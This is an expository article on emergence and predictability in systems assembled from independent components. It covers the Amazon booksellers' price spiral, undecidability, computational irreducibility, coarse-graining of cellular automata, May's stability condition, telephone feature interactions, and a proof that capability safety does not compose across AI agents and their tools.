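# Emergence and self-improvement in technological systems built from many components, and whether their behaviour can be predicted

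## Assembled systems, emergence and prediction: the basic ideas

An assembled system is made by connecting components that different people developed independently. A component is any part that someone can build, test and replace separately, such as a program, a machine or an AI model. Examples of assembled systems include the Internet, power grids, online marketplaces and the software behind most large websites. These systems do things that none of their builders specified. They also improve over the years as their owners replace components, often with nobody in charge of improving the whole. Physicists, philosophers, economists and engineers study the unspecified behaviour as emergence, which in its broadest sense means that a whole has properties its parts lack. Much of their disagreement is about how much of the whole's behaviour someone could have predicted from the parts.

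### Systems that nobody runs as a whole

Systems engineers have a narrower term, "system of systems". Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, gave it two tests. The components must have operational independence, so that each still does useful work if someone takes the whole apart. They must also have managerial independence, meaning that their owners continue to run them, at least partly for their own purposes, while they belong to the whole. An air-defence network of radars, missile batteries and command posts under separate commands passes both tests. A single missile fails them because its motor and sensor are useless apart. Neither test depends on complexity or on the distance between components, and Maier pointed out that an air-defence network can fit on one warship.

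Engineers often credit Maier with a longer list. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in a reference work on systems engineering, adds continual ("evolutionary") development, emergent behaviour and geographical spread, but notes that only the two kinds of independence define the class. The additions are common in such systems, and independence would help explain continual change and emergence. If every owner may alter a component at any time, the whole never reaches a final form, and nobody has the authority or the money to test it from end to end after each change. The whole can then behave unexpectedly, as SEBoK warns, even when engineers understand every component well.

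Maier also sorted these systems by who controls them. A directed system has a central manager and a set purpose. In a collaborative system, such as the Internet, the participants agree on purposes but nobody can force them to comply. A virtual system has neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose. Maier's examples are national economies and the World Wide Web, which was planned for exchanging scientific data but which users turned to commerce, politics and crime. Maier argued that the architecture of all three types consists of the interfaces, the standards by which components exchange messages. These standards are not enough to predict how the whole system will behave, because a standard can specify the form of a message without specifying what the receiver will do in response.

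"Assembled system" is a broader term than Maier's. The International Space Station is an assembled system because different national agencies built its parts, but Maier found that it fell between the categories. Most of the parts could do little alone, and none of the others could fly without one particular Russian component. Engineers call such a system tightly coupled. Coupling is how strongly and quickly a change in one component affects others, and it matters a great deal in accidents.

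### The booksellers' spiral

In April 2011 two sellers on Amazon accidentally produced a small assembled system. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. A day later both new copies were priced near $2.8 million.

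Eisen reloaded the page until he worked out what was happening. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Both were evidently using software. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted its price to be just below the next lowest. He thought bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it charged more to make a profit.

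Write *b*ₙ for bordeebook's price after *n* rounds. Then:

- profnath's next price = 0.9983 × *b*ₙ
- bordeebook's next price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × *b*ₙ ≈ 1.2684 × *b*ₙ
- so *b*ₙ ≈ *b*₀ × 1.2684ⁿ

The price rises by about 27% a round and doubles roughly every three days. Eisen's figures match the formula. He had seen bordeebook's copy at $3,536,675.57, and eight more rounds would raise that to about $23.7 million, the peak he recorded on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had looked at it, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Starting from there, the same two rules would take only about 51 rounds, or some seven weeks, to push the price past $23 million again.

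Neither rule produces runaway prices by itself. Against a rival with a fixed price, profnath's program would stay just below that price and bordeebook's would stay 27% above it. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, prices would have fallen towards zero by about a third of one per cent a round. Whether prices explode or collapse depends on the product of the two multipliers, so neither rule determines it alone. This is emergent behaviour in the plain sense, meaning behaviour of the whole that no component shows alone and that arises from how the components interact.

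The price spiral was also unpredicted, meaning that nobody foresaw it, as far as anyone can tell, since no reasonable seller would have chosen it. But it was not unpredictable, which would mean that nobody could have foreseen it with the knowledge and computation available. Anyone who had both sellers' rules could have computed the spiral on a pocket calculator. The sellers lacked only a little information, which Eisen was able to recover. He worked out both rules from public prices and could then forecast the next price to five significant digits. He could not forecast the day on which somebody would notice, because that depended on a person who appeared in neither rule. Whether a system is predictable therefore depends on which quantity is being predicted and who is supposed to know what.

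A forecast can be useful without being exact. Anyone who knew that the product of the multipliers exceeded 1 could have predicted that the price would climb without limit. If profnath's program had refused to charge more than $500, neither price could have passed $636 once each program had run, however high bordeebook's started. Such predictions, which describe averages, bounds or patterns instead of every detail, are called coarse-grained, and they are often possible when detailed ones are not.

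### Weak and strong emergence

Definitions of emergence differ mainly in how much unpredictability they require. The physicist Ross McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, requires none. He defines an emergent property as a novel one, meaning that the whole has it and the individual parts do not. Shininess is an emergent property of gold because a single gold atom is not shiny, whereas the mass of a gold bar is just the sum of its parts' masses. McKenzie treats unpredictability as a separate characteristic, which nobody has shown to be necessary or sufficient for novelty. The philosopher David Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, objected to definitions this broad because filing cabinets and decks of cards would qualify. His objection is fair if the aim is to pick out something remarkable. For thinking about safety, the broad definition has an advantage, because it treats "emergent" and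 "unpredictable" as separate claims that each need their own evidence.

Philosophers who require more than novelty for emergence distinguish weak from strong emergence, but they draw the line in different places. For Chalmers, a phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level but still deducible. Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997) sets a stricter condition, that one can derive the phenomenon from the rules of the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". This condition depends on whether a shortcut exists, not on whether anyone is surprised. If there is no shortcut, even an ideally fast calculator would have to go through the steps.

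Bedau's illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Some patterns are easy to predict. The "glider", five cells in a certain shape, repeats itself every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Anyone who has followed it through one cycle knows where it will be after a million, if nothing gets in its way. The R pentomino, also five cells, grows irregularly and throws off debris and gliders. Bedau knew no way to find out whether it would grow for ever except to run it and watch.

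The booksellers' spiral is weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense because it surprised people, but it fails Bedau's condition because a one-line formula gives the price after any number of rounds. Bedau's definition is more useful for studying prediction, since surprise varies with the observer. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) also looks for an account that doesn't depend on an observer, and finds it in computational irreducibility, the absence of any shortcut past the intermediate steps.

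Strong emergence is a far bolder idea, in which truths about a phenomenon do not follow from truths about the lower level even in principle. New fundamental laws would have to connect the two. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness, and that a being that knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce everything else, including economics. Bedau found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and of no apparent use to science. The study of marketplaces or computer networks does not depend on settling that dispute, because their recorded behaviour does not require new laws of nature. The practical obstacles to predicting them are missing information and the amount of computation required.

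### Sorting emergence by feedback

*Types and Forms of Emergence*, by the computer scientist Jochen Fromm, proposes a classification based on feedback, above all from the whole to its parts. Engineers may find this classification easier to apply because they can look for feedback.

| Fromm's type | Feedback | Examples | Predictability, according to Fromm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, nominal | None from the whole to the parts | Clocks, steam engines, the pressure of a gas | Predictable |
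| IIa, weak and stable | Negative (damping) | Flocks of birds, prices under supply and demand | In principle, though not in every detail |
| IIb, weak and unstable | Positive (amplifying) | Inflation, fads, market crashes | In principle, though not in every detail |
| III, multiple | Several loops, positive and negative | Stock-market bubbles, animal coat patterns, ecosystems | Chaotic, or not at all |
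| IV, strong | All of these, and between different systems | Life, culture | Not even in principle |

The booksellers' spiral is closest to type IIb. Fromm's account of inflation, in which wages and prices push each other up, has the same form.

The table is a helpful guide to mechanisms, but its last column is weaker. Fromm concluded that stronger emergence makes the result less predictable, but this rests on examples, and some examples go the other way. The spiral was predictable in every detail while it ran, and Fromm files the Game of Life's gliders under type III even though they move in a completely regular way. The entry for type IV also needs care, because Fromm and Chalmers mean different things by "strong". Fromm argues that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible combinations of amino acids or letters, more than any physical computer could work through. This is a limit on computation and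 does not show that life or culture would fail to follow from the facts about their parts. The kind of feedback therefore suggests which systems are likely to be hard to predict, but predictability still has to be checked for each system.

### Three senses of prediction

"Predict" is ambiguous too. McKenzie separates three senses:

- Logical prediction means calculating a property of the whole solely from knowledge of the parts and their interactions.
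- Historical prediction is a matter of record: did anybody forecast the phenomenon before someone observed it? Physicists failed to forecast most new states of matter, including quasicrystals, although they knew the laws that the constituents obey.
- Dynamical prediction means forecasting the course of a system over time. It breaks down in chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow until they swamp the forecast.

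The price spiral was logically predictable, but nobody made a historical prediction of it. It was also dynamically predictable, since a 1% error in the starting price makes every later price wrong by only 1%. Calling a behaviour "unpredicted" means that nobody made a historical prediction of it, whereas calling it "unpredictable" means that logical or dynamical prediction was not possible. People often infer the second from the first, but even a long record of surprises does not justify that inference.

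Hindsight can mislead in the opposite direction, by making behaviour seem more predictable than it was. Theorists explained superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials, but they had decades of measurements to work from, and McKenzie calls such an achievement "post-diction". Similarly, an investigator may correctly reconstruct an accident from the logs without showing that anyone could have predicted it the week before.

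### Changing, adapting and improving

An assembled system can change in three ways that are easy to confuse. Its state can change while its parts stay the same, as when two fixed rules raised the price of the fly book from $2 million to $23 million. A part can adapt, as Bordeebook's program would have done if it had cut its own multiplier after a month without orders. Or an owner can replace a part with a better one, such as a pricing program that caps its price.

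Self-improvement here means only the replacement of parts by better ones. People, or tools that people built, supply the new parts while the system keeps working, and no program has to rewrite itself. When Maier wrote, for example, the migration of the Internet's core protocol from version 4 to version 6 was just beginning. Maier cited an engineers' rule of thumb that complex systems evolve much faster if they have stable intermediate forms, meaning that the half-changed system can already support itself. Recursive technology improvement is the process in which better tools speed up the making of still better tools across many separate systems.

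"Better" always means better by some measure, usually that of the part's owner. A shopkeeper who replaces hand-set prices with a rule like profnath's has arguably upgraded a component, but has also made a price spiral possible. Improvement and emergence are connected because each new part interacts with the old ones in new ways.

Systems built from AI agents can change in all these ways at once. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. The memory, prompts, skills and tools that make the model an agent are called its harness. Several agents that exchange messages or share an environment form a multi-agent system. Even one agent may be an assembled system, if one company trains the model, another writes the harness and a third maintains the tools. The agent's state varies with every message. It can adapt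 by writing notes to its memory, and its owner, or in some designs the agent itself, can replace a prompt, a tool or the entire model. Two such agents are harder to predict from their parts than two booksellers, because nobody can express an agent's response to a message as a single multiplier.

Two questions apply to all these systems. The first is whether somebody who knows the parts can predict what the whole will do, and if so, in how much detail and with how much effort. The second is whether unpredicted behaviour is a separate danger from designed behaviour, which is behaviour that someone specified or trained for, whether or not it is desirable. If a program overcharges because its owner told it to, the problem is in its design. The two booksellers' programs would each have passed a test against a rival with fixed prices, and they went wrong only in combination. When the outcome of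 such a combination is harmful, it is a compositional failure. In April 2011 the only harm was an unsold book, but the same thing can happen to components that control money, electricity or other computers.

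## Theory: when behaviour can be computed from the parts

A one-line formula based on two known rules gives the price of the fly book. Such a calculation is rarely possible for larger systems, and theorists have identified four obstacles: the number of joint states, undecidability, computational irreducibility and chaos. Each has its own mechanism and can occur without the others, although people use the word "unpredictable" for all four.

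### The number of joint states

A joint state is a list of what every component is doing at one moment. If *n* components have *k* possible states each, the system has *k*ⁿ joint states. Thirty online services, each of which can be idle, busy, waiting or failed, have 4³⁰ joint states, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need more than 36 years to check them all. With ten more services, it would need about 38 million years.

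The system has too many possible states to check them all, but prediction seldom requires that. Following the 30 services from one known starting state for a thousand steps takes only 30,000 updates. The number of states becomes an obstacle when someone wants a guarantee that covers every one. Even then, a tester can try every combination of two services' states with little computation. Thirty services form 435 pairs, and each pair has 16 joint states, which makes 6,960 checks. Those checks could still miss a fault that occurs only when three services are in particular states at once.

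A system can also have a huge number of possible states, of which only a few may occur or persist. McKenzie gives the example of a chain of ten amino acids, which has about 10¹³ possible sequences. Only those that fold quickly into a stable shape can work as proteins. Similarly, a game of chess may involve some 10⁵⁰ sequences of moves, yet players understand games through about 50 common patterns. The number of joint states is therefore an upper limit on the work of prediction, and the system's structure may reduce that work a great deal.

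### Questions that no general procedure can answer

No procedure can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether the system will ever reach a given state, such as a complete shutdown. This follows from work that the mathematician Alan Turing published in 1936. Mathematicians call such a question undecidable.

The proof begins by assuming that a program, Checker, can read any other program together with its input and always report correctly whether that program will eventually stop. A second program, Contrary, could then read a program's text and use Checker to determine what would happen if that program ran on its own text. Contrary loops for ever if Checker reports that the program would stop, and stops if Checker reports that it would run for ever. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when Checker reports that it will not. Checker is wrong about Contrary,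 so a perfect Checker cannot exist. Since "stopped" is one possible choice of P, a perfect procedure for the engineer's question cannot exist either.

The result also applies to any system that can simulate any computer. The Game of Life is one such system, and Zwirn notes that no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, stress that the limit remains even with a complete description of the rules and the starting state.

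Undecidability is limited in two ways. First, it concerns procedures that must work for every system, and particular cases can still be easy. For example, a lone glider will never die out. Second, it concerns systems with no limit on their size. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues assume infinitely many possible states, whereas a real computer has a fixed amount of memory. A closed system that follows fixed rules and has only *N* joint states must return to an earlier state within *N* steps and then repeat itself, so an engineer could run it for *N* steps and see whether P occurs. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) includes the corresponding lemma, that questions about reaching a state or stopping are decidable for machines with finitely many configurations.

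In practice, *N* may be far too large for any computer to work through. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. For real machines, then, the theorem is an idealisation, and the engineer's actual obstacle is the number of joint states. A cleverer method may overcome that obstacle, whereas no method can answer every case of an undecidable question.

### Processes without shortcuts

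Even when running a system would answer a question, there may be no faster way to answer it. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" for this.

Zwirn illustrates this with Langton's ant, an imaginary insect on a grid of black and white squares. The ant turns right on a black square and left on a white one, then changes the square's colour and moves forward by one. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it starts to build a straight track by repeating the same 104 steps. When Zwirn wrote in 2023, nobody had proved that this must happen, and people knew it only from running the ant. Once the track has begun, the ant's later position can be calculated without running every step, because each cycle of 104 steps moves it by the same amount. A system can therefore be hard to predict at one stage and easy to predict at another.

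"No shortcut" is difficult to define exactly, because a program might avoid the system's own steps but take others that differ only trivially, which should hardly count as a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed a stricter definition. Roughly, a process is irreducible if every program that calculates its *n*th state has to pass through close approximations of all the earlier states, where "close" means that each can be turned into the actual state with very little extra work. They proved that, for such a process, no program can find the *n*th state faster than the best program that lists every state in order. But Zwirn reported in 2023 that nobody had yet proved any function to be irreducible in this sense, though Langton's ant and several other processes were candidates. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) says that we usually do not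 know whether shortcuts exist or how to search for them systematically.

Simulation would still be possible even in a proven case. If a shop's pricing program acts once a day, a computer can simulate a thousand years of its decisions in moments. This speed advantage shrinks when the components are themselves programs running at full speed, since the simulation may need as much computing as the original. Simulation also requires the exact rules and starting state, and in chaotic systems small errors in that state grow rapidly.

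### Small errors that grow

Chaos, in which tiny errors in the starting state grow, appears even in a simple process: take a number between 0 and 1, double it, discard anything before the decimal point, and repeat. Start one copy at 0.3 and another at 0.300001. After ten steps they have reached 0.2 and about 0.201. After nineteen they are at 0.4 and about 0.92, and one value no longer helps to estimate the other. The error doubles at every step, so measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only ten steps.

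This process is chaotic but not irreducible, because it has an exact shortcut. The number after *n* steps is the part of 2ⁿ*x* that follows the decimal point, where *x* is the starting value. In the Game of Life, we can record the starting pattern without error, but a forecast may still require running it. Better measurement therefore improves predictions of a chaotic process slightly, but it does not remove the need to run a process that has no shortcut.

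A system's overall behaviour can be very predictable even when its parts behave chaotically. An office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) points out that each follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The air pressure can still be forecast without knowing those paths.

### Prediction at a larger scale

Physicists have long known which large-scale quantities to use for gases. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked whether such quantities also exist for systems that seem predictable only by simulating every step. They reported the result briefly in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) and at length in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

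Their test cases were the elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells, and at every step a cell's new colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns a new colour to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some rules produce patterns that quickly settle down. Others produce patterns that look random or contain structures that move and collide.

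Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a simplified description of each rule by the following procedure:

1. Divide the row into blocks of *N* cells.
2. For every possible arrangement of three neighbouring blocks, run the rule for *N* steps and record what the middle block becomes.
3. Choose a projection, which replaces each block by a single coarse cell and throws away some of the information in it.
4. Check whether the coarse colours of three neighbouring blocks always determine the next coarse colour of the middle one. If they do, the coarse cells obey a rule of their own. If they do not, try another projection or another *N*.

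In symbols, with *f* for the block rule from step 2, *P* for the projection and *g* for the coarse rule, the condition is

*P*(*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃)) = *g*(*P*(*x*₁), *P*(*x*₂), *P*(*x*₃))

for all possible blocks *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Running the system and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then running the coarse rule. The condition allows no approximation, so a coarse rule that passes is right for every starting row and for as long as anyone cares to run it.

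Under rule 146, for example, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which they coloured black only if the whole block was black. The coarse cells then followed rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, so black regions steadily shrink.

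This is because, under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier. No new stretch of three or more black cells can form, and existing ones lose a cell at each end per step. We can therefore predict that a stretch of 99 black cells will shrink to fewer than three after 49 steps, whatever happens around it. When Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small segment of the starting row, the differences in detail spread without limit, but the coarse picture did not change if the altered block kept its coarse colour.

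Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white exchanged. They suspected that these rules failed because computing power ran out, since blocks of N cells have 2 to the power 2ᴺ two-colour projections and they could try all of them only up to blocks of four.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later extended the search for links between elementary rules to blocks of seven. Trying every projection at a millisecond each would have taken more than 10²⁷ years. Their program built each projection piece by piece and dropped it as soon as two pieces conflicted, which made the search possible on an ordinary laptop. It found 56 new links, all with blocks of five or six.

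The most striking success, a prediction about rule 110, is also the least useful. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so some questions about its future are undecidable. (Israeli and Goldenfeld also call it irreducible, but they use the two words interchangeably. Under Zwirn's stricter definition, its irreducibility was still unproved in 2023.) Israeli and Goldenfeld noticed that rule 110 never produces the sequence white, black, white, black, white, which can therefore appear only in the starting row. If each block of five cells is treated as one coarse cell, black for that sequence and white for any other, the whole coarse row turns white after one step and stays white. This correctly predicts something about a system with undecidable behaviour, though they admitted that it is trivial. A safety engineer wants predictions of this form, that a certain state will never occur again. But they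 chose this state because rule 110 never produces it, and nobody had any reason to care whether it occurred.

In a more instructive example that they constructed, each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The combined system is as complicated as rule 110, but the letters do not affect the digits, so anyone who cares only about the digits can predict them with the simple rule. Sometimes the available description is also a natural one. Rule 184 models traffic in a single lane, where a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. With blocks of two cells, the coarse colours correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and jams, apart from small errors at the edges of a jam.

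Israeli and Goldenfeld offered a reason why coarse descriptions might be common. The table of results for large blocks is enormous, but a very short program can generate it from the original rule, so the table contains little information for its size. In their numerical experiments, tables with less information for their size more often had a valid projection. They concluded that almost all cellular automata probably have a coarse description at a large enough scale, but they had no proof. The argument may not carry over to assembled systems, because it depends on every cell always following the same rule. In an assembled system, each component may have its own rule, and its owner may replace it at any time, so the information needed to describe the whole grows with the number of components. Their result shows that a system can be complicated in detail and still be predictable at a larger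 scale, but it doesn't establish that a particular power grid has a simple large-scale description, or that the description would include blackouts.

### May's stability condition

Another kind of coarse-grained prediction uses only statistics of the interactions. In 1972 the theorist Robert May produced a counterexample to the belief, once widespread among ecologists, that a richer network of species would be more stable because a disturbance had more routes by which to spread out and fade. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes the counterexample as a toy model and "something of a polemic", intended to make ecologists more careful about stability. Its mathematics applies equally to machines or firms.

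May considered *n* parts in balance. Each part, if pushed slightly away from balance on its own, returns at a rate of 1. The connectance *C* is the probability that one part directly affects another. Where there is an effect, its size is a random number with an average of zero and a typical size of *s*, so effects are as likely to be positive as negative. (Ecologists usually write σ for this interaction strength and *S* for the number of species.)

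Small disturbances near the balance point follow a linear equation, d*x*/d*t* = *Mx*. Here *x* lists how far each part is from balance, and *M* is a table of each part's effect on every other, with −1 on the diagonal for each part's own return to balance. Any disturbance is a mixture of basic patterns, each of which grows or fades at its own rate. These rates are the real parts of the eigenvalues of *M*, which can be calculated from the table. The system is stable if all the rates are negative.

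For large *n*, the eigenvalues of the random interactions alone spread evenly over a disc, centred on zero, with radius *s*√(*nC*). The −1 on the diagonal shifts the disc one unit to the left. All the eigenvalues then have negative real parts if the radius is less than 1, so the system is almost surely stable when

*s*√(*nC*) < 1

and almost surely unstable when the value is greater than 1. Take *s* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.2. With 10 parts the value is 0.5 × √2 ≈ 0.71, which is on the stable side. With 50 parts it is 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.58, and the system is almost surely unstable. The change comes at 20 parts. Every part would be stable alone, and the instability exists only because of the connections.

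*nC* is roughly the number of other parts that directly affect each part. In the example, it rises from 2 to 10 as the system grows. If new parts joined but each part was still affected by only two others, the value would stay at 0.71. The condition is therefore a reason for concern about systems in which each new part connects to a fixed share of the existing parts, rather than about size itself.

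An unstable system can still be predictable in some respects. May's condition uses only three numbers, rather than a list of every interaction, to predict whether small disturbances will grow at first. It does not predict where the system ends up, which could be a collapse, a steady oscillation or a different balance.

### How the pattern of interactions moves the threshold

May's model sets the effect of one part on another at random, without regard to the effect in return. This matters even in a system of two parts. Suppose each part returns to balance at rate 1 on its own and affects the other with strength 2. If both effects are positive, a rise in one part raises the other, which raises the first again, and the disturbance grows. If one effect is positive and the other negative, as with a predator and its prey, a rise in either part changes the other in a way that pushes the first back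 down. Both parts then swing back and forth, but the swings die away.

In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, a 2011 preprint of an article that *Nature* published in 2012, Allesina and Tang analysed networks made up entirely of such pairs. When the two effects in each pair have opposite signs, May's disc becomes a tall, narrow ellipse, which can be much larger before it crosses zero. If the effects have the same sign, the ellipse is wide and crosses zero sooner. The table applies their conditions to the example with *s* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.2.

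| Effects within each pair | Condition for stability | Size at which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random, as May assumed | *s*√(*nC*) < 1 | 20 parts |
| Opposite signs (predator and prey) | *s*√(*nC*) < 2.75 | 152 parts |
| Same sign, positive in some pairs and negative in others | *s*√(*nC*) < 0.61 | 8 parts |
| All positive (mutual benefit) | *s*(*n* − 1)*C* < 1.25 | 14 parts |

Changing how the signs of the effects are arranged can reverse both earlier results, even if the average strength and the number of connections stay the same. The 50-part system, with a value of 1.58, is stable if the effects within each pair have opposite signs. The 10-part system, at 0.71, is unstable if they share a sign. The result for 10 parts is only a rough guide, since Allesina and Tang found the approximation to be very accurate from about 50 species upwards. The last row grows with *n* instead of its square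 root, so mutual reinforcement becomes the most dangerous pattern in large systems. The booksellers' programs reinforced each other in this way, since each raised its price when the other did.

More realistic networks were not always more stable. Allesina and Tang generated 1,000 random networks for each pattern and size and recorded the largest size at which at least half were stable. In one set of simulations, this limit was 745 species for unstructured predator–prey networks. It fell to 649 when they arranged the feeding links according to one standard food-web model, and to 295 with another. They also found that many weak interactions made predator–prey networks less stable, contrary to the common view among ecologists.

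The published version of *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* adds that stable predator–prey networks can be arbitrarily large if the pairs are tightly coupled. This is because, when the two effects in a pair are almost exact opposites, they nearly cancel and the ellipse becomes extremely narrow. Tight coupling is stabilising here because of the sign of the feedback, although most discussions of accidents treat it as a danger.

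This work leaves May's calculation intact but changes how it is interpreted. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), a theoretical review, argues that the result has lasted because it directs attention to the structures that keep real ecosystems stable, not because it shows that they must be unstable. Applying the original condition to a network of companies or programs assumes that they affect each other at random. Engineers who add feedback controls and firms that copy one another both violate that assumption, with opposite effects on stability.

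### From general limits to a particular system

*Will a Large Complex System be Stable?* (Thorne, 2026) replaces May's random model with a test for one system whose actual interactions are known. The system is stable near its balance point if and only if the disturbances of its parts can be weighted so that their combined size always falls, whatever the disturbance. A computer can search for such a weighting efficiently and calculate a minimum speed of recovery. The test works even when the parts differ in how strongly they regulate themselves, and it works for any pattern of connections.

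Thorne's test and Turing's theorem are compatible because they concern different tasks. The theorem implies that any method for predicting whether systems reach a given state must fail on some system. An engineer needs a method that works only on one system or a restricted class of systems, and can often choose the class. For instance, if a host computer stops every program after 1,000 steps, it is easy to determine whether a program will stop.

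To prove that a particular engineered system is unpredictable, someone would have to specify a quantity and show that no method could forecast it with the information and computing power available. The theory offers little help with this. Undecidability does not strictly apply to a machine with fixed memory, and as of 2023 irreducibility remained unproved even for Langton's ant. A search found no coarse description for 16 of the automata, but that does not prove that none exists. Chaos theory helps most, because an engineer can measure how fast errors grow in a given system and work out when a detailed forecast will become useless, though averages and bounds may remain predictable long after that.

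A system for which no such proof exists can still be unpredictable in practice. All these methods start from known rules, and Thorne's test requires knowing the strength of every interaction near the balance point. In most assembled systems nobody has measured those strengths, and they can change whenever an owner replaces a component.

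## Proofs about whether safe parts make a safe whole

The owner of an assembled system rarely knows every interaction in it, but suppliers can test each component against its specification and sometimes prove that it complies. Whether these results carry over to the whole system depends on the property. A property is compositional if the system always has it when every component does. Being free of lead is compositional, but many safety properties are not.

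### Two telephone features that conflict

Telephone companies ran into this problem as they added features to the basic call. A feature interaction occurs when one feature changes how another behaves. *Feature interaction*, a research review by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003), explains that different developers usually add features at different times and test each one alone.

Suppose Alice subscribes to call screening and has listed Carol's number as one her phone must not reach. Bob subscribes to call forwarding and sends his calls to Carol.

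1. Alice dials Bob.
2. The screening feature looks for Bob's number on Alice's list, does not find it and lets the call through.
3. Bob's forwarding feature redirects the call to Carol.
4. Carol's phone rings, and the network connects Alice to the number she had blocked.

Both features did what their developers specified. If the network refused to forward the call, Alice's screening would work but Bob's forwarding would not. Debugging either feature won't resolve the conflict, because somebody has to decide which subscriber's wishes come first.

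One group of formal methods that Calder and colleagues review defines when two features interact. Let *S* be the basic telephone service, *F*₁ and *F*₂ two features, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ the properties that the respective features should have. The features interact if *S* with *F*₁ satisfies *P*₁ and *S* with *F*₂ satisfies *P*₂, but *S* with both features does not satisfy both *P*₁ and *P*₂.

According to Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, the usual cause is that a new service violates an assumption that an older one relies on. Screening works only if the number Alice dials belongs to the phone that will ring, which was true before call forwarding was invented. The same assumption fails in an example from the *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, where Carol has switched on Do Not Disturb but her phone rings anyway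 because the feature does not apply to forwarded calls.

Competing vendors may also release services without specifications, so Kolberg and Magill designed a quick test that needs very little information. For each service, an engineer writes down who triggers it, which connection the caller attempted and which connection results. For example, forwarding turns "Alice to Bob" into "Alice to Carol", and screening turns "Alice to Carol" into "Alice to a recorded announcement". One of their rules flags this pair because forwarding creates the connection that screening blocks. The test ignores timing and compares only two services at a time, and an engineer still has to examine each flagged pair. But it can find a possible conflict before anyone connects the services, and it doesn't require their code.

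### A counterexample with three capabilities

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a general result of this kind for AI agents and their tools. Spera represents each capability of a system, such as searching for flights, as a node. In an ordinary graph, an arrow from one node to another means that the first capability is enough to provide the second. But some capabilities require several others at once. In Spera's travel-booking example, a system can offer a discounted package only if it can book a flight, book a hotel and arrange insurance. Such an AND-dependency is represented by a hyperedge, an arrow that starts from several nodes and takes effect only when the system has all of those capabilities.

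The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything that *A* makes possible. It is built by starting with *A* and repeatedly adding whatever the arrows and hyperedges provide until nothing new appears. Spera counts *A* as safe if cl(*A*) contains no forbidden capability.

The counterexample has three nodes, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one hyperedge, from *u*₁ and *u*₂ together to *f*. Only *f* is forbidden. For instance, *u*₁ could be reading patients' medical records, *u*₂ posting on a public website, and *f* publishing the records. Then:

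- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is safe
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe

A graph in which every arrow starts from a single node cannot represent this situation. For the combined system to reach *f*, the graph would need a path to *f* from *u*₁ or from *u*₂. Each arrow on that path needs only one capability, so the component with the starting capability could follow the whole path alone and would already have been unsafe. The graph must therefore either classify a harmless component as unsafe or leave out the dangerous combination. Spera acknowledges that an analyst could add an artificial node for "has both", but a special rule would have to make that node active only when both arrows reach it, and this rule is the same AND-dependency.

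Testing the two components together would reveal this particular danger, though tests of pairs would again miss one that needed three components.

Spera calls the counterexample "intentionally minimal" and does not present the mathematics as new. Logicians knew of equivalent results, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine harmless-looking privileges. Spera's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents, and its usefulness there depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, combining two components pools everything they can do, and a system never loses a capability, so adding a component can never shrink the closure. Engineers add filters to make systems safer, but a filter that stops medical records from reaching the website cannot be a component in this model. An analyst would have to represent it by deleting the hyperedge.

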